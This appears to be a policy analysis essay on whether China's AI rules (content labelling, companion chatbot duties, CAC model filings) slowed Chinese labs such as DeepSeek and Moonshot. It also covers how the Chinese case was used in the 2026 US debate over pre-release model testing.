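Several new rules do appear to tighten regulation. In March 2025 regulators adopted measures requiring providers to label AI-generated content, both visibly and in the file's metadata, from that September. In April 2026 the CAC and four other agencies issued rules for chatbots that imitate a person and offer continuing emotional interaction. According to *Love, Simulated* (Roeingh, 2026), the main duties are that providers may not offer virtual partners to minors, must remind users to take a break after two hours, and must contact a guardian or emergency contact if a user appears to be in danger of suicide. Fines range from 10,000 to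 100,000 yuan, the range the CAC dropped from its 2023 draft, and can reach 200,000 yuan if a violation harms someone's life or health.

Alibaba closed its companion service on 15 July 2026, the day these rules came into force, and Tencent had closed its own two weeks earlier. ByteDance removed companions from Doubao, an app with about 345 million monthly users, but gave people three months to move their data to a sister app. Ding had expected officials to soften the December 2025 draft, as they had softened an earlier draft in 2023, but any changes they made were not enough to keep these companions available. Also in July 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China announced that the first stage of its campaign had dealt with more than 14,000 non-compliant AI products.

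It is less clear that confidence caused any of this. The deepfake rules of January 2023 already required labels, so the 2025 measures extended an existing policy. The rules on AI companions responded to a new product and to fears that teenagers would become dependent on it, and some observers also see a link to China's falling birth rate. The European Commission proposed similar protections for minors in September 2026, and few people would attribute that proposal to Europe's confidence in its AI industry.

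The CAC also made ordinary filings easier during the same period, which does not fit a simple cycle. Singer and Sheehan suggest two reasons why it could risk doing so. Officials have become more confident that they can control what models produce. And a chatbot answers one person at a time, so a forbidden answer about Tiananmen does less damage than a social media post that reaches millions. If they are right, officials may tighten control in some areas because they are confident in China's technology, even as their confidence in censorship lets them loosen it elsewhere.

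The strongest support for their theory comes from outside the filing regime. After DeepSeek's breakthrough, authorities in its home province reportedly began screening the company's potential investors and told headhunters not to approach its staff, and some employees surrendered their passports. Restrictions like these could affect research directly, whereas the rules on labels and companions mostly affect how companies design and release products.

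A national AI law would be a better test if it covered general-purpose models. In July 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission, which had helped soften the rules three years earlier, called for faster work on a national AI law.

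## What DeepSeek's success changed in the debate

In late December 2024 DeepSeek published V3, a language model whose final training run used about $5.6 million of computing time, by the company's account. On 20 January 2025 it released R1, a reasoning model built on V3. Ball (2025), in *What DeepSeek r1 Means—and What It Doesn’t*, judged that R1 matched or nearly matched OpenAI's o1 on tests of mathematics, science and programming, four months after OpenAI first showed o1. Within a week DeepSeek's app was the most downloaded free app on Apple's American store. Nvidia then lost more than $600 billion in market value in a single day, according to *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS.

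The $5.6 million figure leaves out the chips themselves, the staff and hundreds of earlier experiments. The consulting firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek and its parent had spent about $1.6 billion on servers. But the model was real, and American researchers soon reproduced some of the results.

DeepSeek did this as a regulated company. Xinhua reported that it was on the CAC's list of filed services by the end of March 2025, but did not say when it had filed or for which model. Trivium China's *Seeking the next DeepSeek*, an analysis of the CAC's records up to April 2025, counts three registrations for DeepSeek and 66 for Alibaba and its affiliates. Many of Alibaba's are for products such as a logistics model and a helper for restaurants on its delivery app, so the paperwork seems to depend more on how many products a company offers than on how much research it does.

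DeepSeek's three registrations may also indicate how often a lab has to wait for review. The count covers both large-model filings and the older algorithm registrations. Between May 2024 and January 2025 alone, DeepSeek released V2, V3 and R1. If any of the three registrations is for an algorithm, DeepSeek cannot have made a separate large-model filing for each model. That would help start-ups, which have the most to lose from repeated reviews. However, officials may check new versions without adding them to the list.

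### From years behind to months behind

The Chinese researchers whom Toner, Xiao and Ding consulted in 2023 thought their country's models were at least two or three years behind. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April that the best Chinese models trailed by "several months or more".

These estimates are not strictly comparable. The first was the opinion of people in the field, while Chan relied on benchmarks, which only cover models that outsiders can test. For example, when R1 matched o1, OpenAI had announced a better model, o3, but not released it. Even so, a fall from years to months is too large to be explained by the difference in method. The fall has not been steady, either. In June 2026 Sheehan thought that American companies had regained some of their advantage during the previous year, and pointed to the hacking abilities of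 Anthropic's Mythos model.

### Sheehan's argument

Sheehan used this history to argue that the United States can regulate AI and still compete. For four years, he writes, China has had "the world's most extensive and burdensome AI regulations". When the Interim Measures took effect in 2023, China's best models were far behind and seemed likely to fall further back, but Chinese companies largely caught up. He concludes that American politicians should not reject a rule merely because China might benefit.

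He says outright that regulation did not cause China's catch-up and that Washington should not copy Beijing. He credits the catch-up mainly to capital, talent and computing power, which he says matter much more than policy. China produces more top AI researchers than any other country, and companies like Alibaba have the engineers and equipment to build large models.

Sheehan also thinks the design of the rules limited the damage. China issued narrow regulations quickly rather than writing one comprehensive law like the European Union's. It reused tools from earlier regulations and left many details to technical standards that companies help to write, an approach officials call "small, fast, flexible". In 2022 the regulators had only a crude understanding of algorithms, but years of meeting with companies and reviewing test results have made their enforcement more reasonable.

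This explanation makes the argument more plausible but narrower. If officials enforced the rules flexibly, as Zhang also believes, China's success shows that labs can thrive under rules that are strict on paper. It is weaker evidence that they can thrive under rules enforced to the letter. Sheehan can accept this limit, because his immediate aim was to answer opponents of a voluntary American testing programme, which is lighter than even a flexibly enforced Chinese regime.

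### Would Chinese labs be further ahead without the rules?

China's progress refutes the prediction that censorship and filing requirements would keep its labs years behind. The rules may still have slowed those labs, but nobody can observe how the same labs would have done without them. If the best Chinese models are eight months behind, for example, compliance could account for two of those months or none, and R1 and every later Chinese model are consistent with either possibility.

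Many commentators took DeepSeek's R1 as proof that export controls on chips had failed. CSIS replied that they had ignored how much further China might have got with unrestricted access to chips, and thought it entirely possible that China would have been in the lead. If that reply is right, R1's success doesn't show that regulation had no effect either, because Chinese developers might have got further without it.

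DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said that American chip restrictions force Chinese companies to use two to four times as much computing power for the same result. Sheehan gives no comparable estimate for the filing regime, and he cites no study that compares companies under heavier and lighter rules.

Such a study could compare labs that serve the public with labs that sell only to businesses, before and after August 2023. It would be hard to do well because the two groups differ in their customers and funding, some business products also had to go through the filing, and a researcher would need the companies' own records to learn how long each one waited.

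### Was DeepSeek a special case?

A slow approval was less of a threat to DeepSeek than to most Chinese start-ups. By mid-2022 its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had bought more than 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips, then the best available, and spent 1.2 billion yuan (about $180 million) on two data centres. Only four other Chinese companies, all large technology firms, had as many of these chips. High-Flyer may have put another 3 billion yuan into the lab itself, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Predicting the Next ‘DeepSeek Event’*. DeepSeek could therefore do research for years without earning anything from a chatbot.

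It also released its models as open weights, which developers abroad could download whatever the CAC thought of the Chinese app.

Official favour probably mattered less, at least before R1. The Jamestown Foundation points out that the science ministry had certified a High-Flyer company as a "high-tech enterprise", which can bring tax breaks and other support. But more than 13,000 companies in the same province had that status in 2023.

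The other Chinese labs are better evidence than DeepSeek, because most of them were not funded by a hedge fund. ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI in 2025, Wrapped* (2025) describes early doubts that start-ups with less capital could repeat what DeepSeek had done. Moonshot dispelled those doubts in July 2025 with its Kimi K2 model, and Z.ai, MiniMax and Alibaba's Qwen team followed. Moonshot is stronger evidence than Alibaba, which had the money to wait for approvals. Officials had put Moonshot and other start-ups through the 2024 reviews, and Moonshot still produced a leading model a year later.

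These labs are the survivors, however, and the companies that gave up on generative AI do not appear in any ranking of models.

Most of the successful labs also copied DeepSeek's open-weight strategy, which gave them users beyond the filing regime's reach. Chan reports that Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, and that Airbnb's customer service agent relies heavily on Qwen. This wider use helps the labs with feedback and reputation more than with revenue. American companies, which mostly charge for access to closed models, earn far more.

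One well-known start-up, Butterfly Effect, did leave China. It launched Manus, an AI agent that could carry out tasks such as sorting job applications, in March 2025. By July it had moved to Singapore and laid off most of its staff in Beijing and Wuhan. ChinaTalk suggests that the company wanted American capital and a global market. The US Treasury had been examining an American firm's investment in it, so American rules may have had more to do with the move than Chinese regulation, which critics worry drives companies away.

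DeepSeek is becoming a more ordinary company as it takes on outside investors. It raised about 50 billion yuan in its first outside funding round in 2026, according to China Money Network's *DeepSeek Nears $12 Billion Funding Round Supported by Tencent and CATL* (2026). Liang contributed roughly 20 billion yuan of his own money, and Tencent, the battery maker CATL and China's national AI fund also took part. By October DeepSeek was reportedly raising another 100 billion yuan (about $15 billion), according to EconoTimes' *Bloomberg Reports DeepSeek Round at 100 Billion Yuan, About Twice June Raise* (2026). It is also preparing to list on the Shanghai stock exchange. Outside shareholders will probably expect revenue, so a delayed product could hurt DeepSeek more now than it would have in 2024.

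### Chips, money and talent

In July 2024 Liang said that money had never been DeepSeek's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". He was discussing fundraising, not comparing chips with regulation, and the head of a Chinese company has good reason not to criticise the CAC in public. But other evidence supports his claim about chips. After R1 made DeepSeek famous, its service suffered outages and it had to stop accepting new users. DeepSeek blamed cyberattacks, but CSIS thinks it lacked the computing power to serve so many people. The Carnegie Endowment paper adds that a shortage of high-end chips may have delayed R1's successor.

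DeepSeek was also lucky with timing. The first American export controls, in October 2022, had a gap that let Nvidia sell China the H800, a slightly weakened version of its best chip. Washington closed the gap a year later, two months after the Interim Measures took effect. DeepSeek says it trained V3 on H800s. Chinese labs did much of their catching up while they still had a stock of good American chips, which may have offset some of the burden the Interim Measures placed on them.

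The spending gap between American and Chinese companies has since become very large. Alibaba plans to invest just over $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year. Microsoft spent around $80 billion in 2025. Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta together planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, an average of more than $160 billion each, about nine times Alibaba's yearly figure. Chinese companies also get less for their money, because they are barred from buying most of the best chips and Chinese factories struggle to make good substitutes in large numbers.

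A gap that size could explain why Chinese models are several months behind, even if the filing regime had no effect. It is more surprising that they are not further behind. Talent is part of the reason. CSIS notes that DeepSeek's technical team had trained almost entirely in China, and Chan credits Chinese labs with real advances in making models cheaper to run.

Another part is distillation, in which a lab trains its model on the answers of a better one. V3's output often identified it as an OpenAI model, which suggests that DeepSeek had trained it on answers from OpenAI's models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have since accused Chinese labs of doing this on a large scale. Chan takes the accusations seriously but thinks distillation can improve a model only to a limited extent.

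Distillation also makes the effect of regulation harder to see. A lab delayed by a slow approval can make up some of the lost time by training on the outputs of models American companies have since released. The measured gap between Chinese and American models would then stay small even if the rules slowed development significantly.

### How both sides use China in Washington

In 2023 Toner, Xiao and Ding argued that the United States could regulate AI without hurting its ability to compete, because China was far behind. Three years later Sheehan reached the same conclusion, but on the grounds that China had caught up while regulating. The two arguments have different premises, and DeepSeek affected them differently.

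The 2023 argument relied partly on the size of the lead. A country that is two or three years ahead can lose six months to regulation and stay comfortably in front, but a country that is several months ahead might not. DeepSeek's success therefore weakened this argument, although the 2023 point about China's dependence on American chips has held up well. Sheehan's argument depends on regulation imposing little burden rather than on a large lead, and China's progress alone cannot establish that the burden is small.

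Toner has since given another reason to think governments have time to act. In the ChinaTalk interview *Helen Toner Takes the Reins at CSET* (2025), she suggested that AI may stay "jagged", meaning very good at some tasks and surprisingly bad at others. Progress would then be slower, giving governments time to reflect and experiment. She was not certain of this, but her argument does not depend on where China stands in AI. Ding's more recent comments on how Chinese companies push back against regulators fit Sheehan's account of companies helping to shape the rules.

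Opponents of regulation drew the opposite lesson from DeepSeek. Eight days after R1's release, Ball, then at the Mercatus Center, wrote that the greater danger came from US state legislatures, where analysts expected as many as a thousand AI bills that year. He feared that a patchwork of vague and conflicting laws could cost the United States its lead. His essay does not mention that DeepSeek had to comply with binding national rules in China.

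The dispute peaked in May 2026. Mythos had proved able to find and exploit software flaws on its own, and the *New York Times* reported that the White House was considering a government review of new models before release. Later that month, President Trump was due to sign an order creating a testing programme that would begin 90 days before a model's release. He cancelled the signing hours beforehand, saying the United States was leading China and he did not want to "get in the way of that lead". On 2 June he signed a version that shortened the period to 30 days and kept testing voluntary.

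About two days after the *Times* report appeared, Loesel (2026), a policy analyst at the James Madison Institute, argued against a mandatory review in *Washington Doesn’t Need Beijing’s AI Playbook*. He argued that such rules grow, but did not claim that China's had slowed its labs. China's registry began as a light requirement that companies could meet after launch, and became a licence once officials started withholding approval. An American agency whose approval labs needed before they could earn revenue could likewise start by demanding safeguards against cyberattacks and later ask why a model disagrees with federal policy.

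The success of DeepSeek and Moonshot does not answer this objection, because a licensing system can be open to political abuse without slowing development. The objection also holds against Sheehan's point that the American proposals are far lighter than the Chinese rules, since Loesel worries about what those proposals would become. The Chinese record supports him only in part. The CAC has since eased the procedure for apps built on filed models. It was also China's internet censor long before it reviewed chatbots, so political control was a purpose of the review from the start.

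Loesel's proposal was close to what Trump eventually signed. He wanted labs to keep sharing models voluntarily with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body in the Commerce Department. He cited a suggestion by Ball and Kevin Frazier that labs do this a few weeks before release. The two sides therefore disagreed more about mandatory review than about testing itself.

Opponents could also argue, though Loesel does not, that a delay might set American labs back more than Chinese ones. Chinese labs were behind and could partly make up a delay by copying, whereas American labs are in front and have nobody to distil from. If that is right, China's experience understates how much regulation would slow the leader.

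As with the Chinese reviews, the effect of a wait depends largely on whether it delays research or only release. Suppose American labs are six months ahead and hold back every new model for 30 days. If they keep training during the wait, each model reaches the public a month late and the visible lead shrinks once, to five months. If each wait also delayed work on the next model by a month, the lead would be gone after six models. Even in the first case, the lead may shrink by less than a month, because Chinese labs cannot distil a model until they have access to it, so the wait would slow them too.
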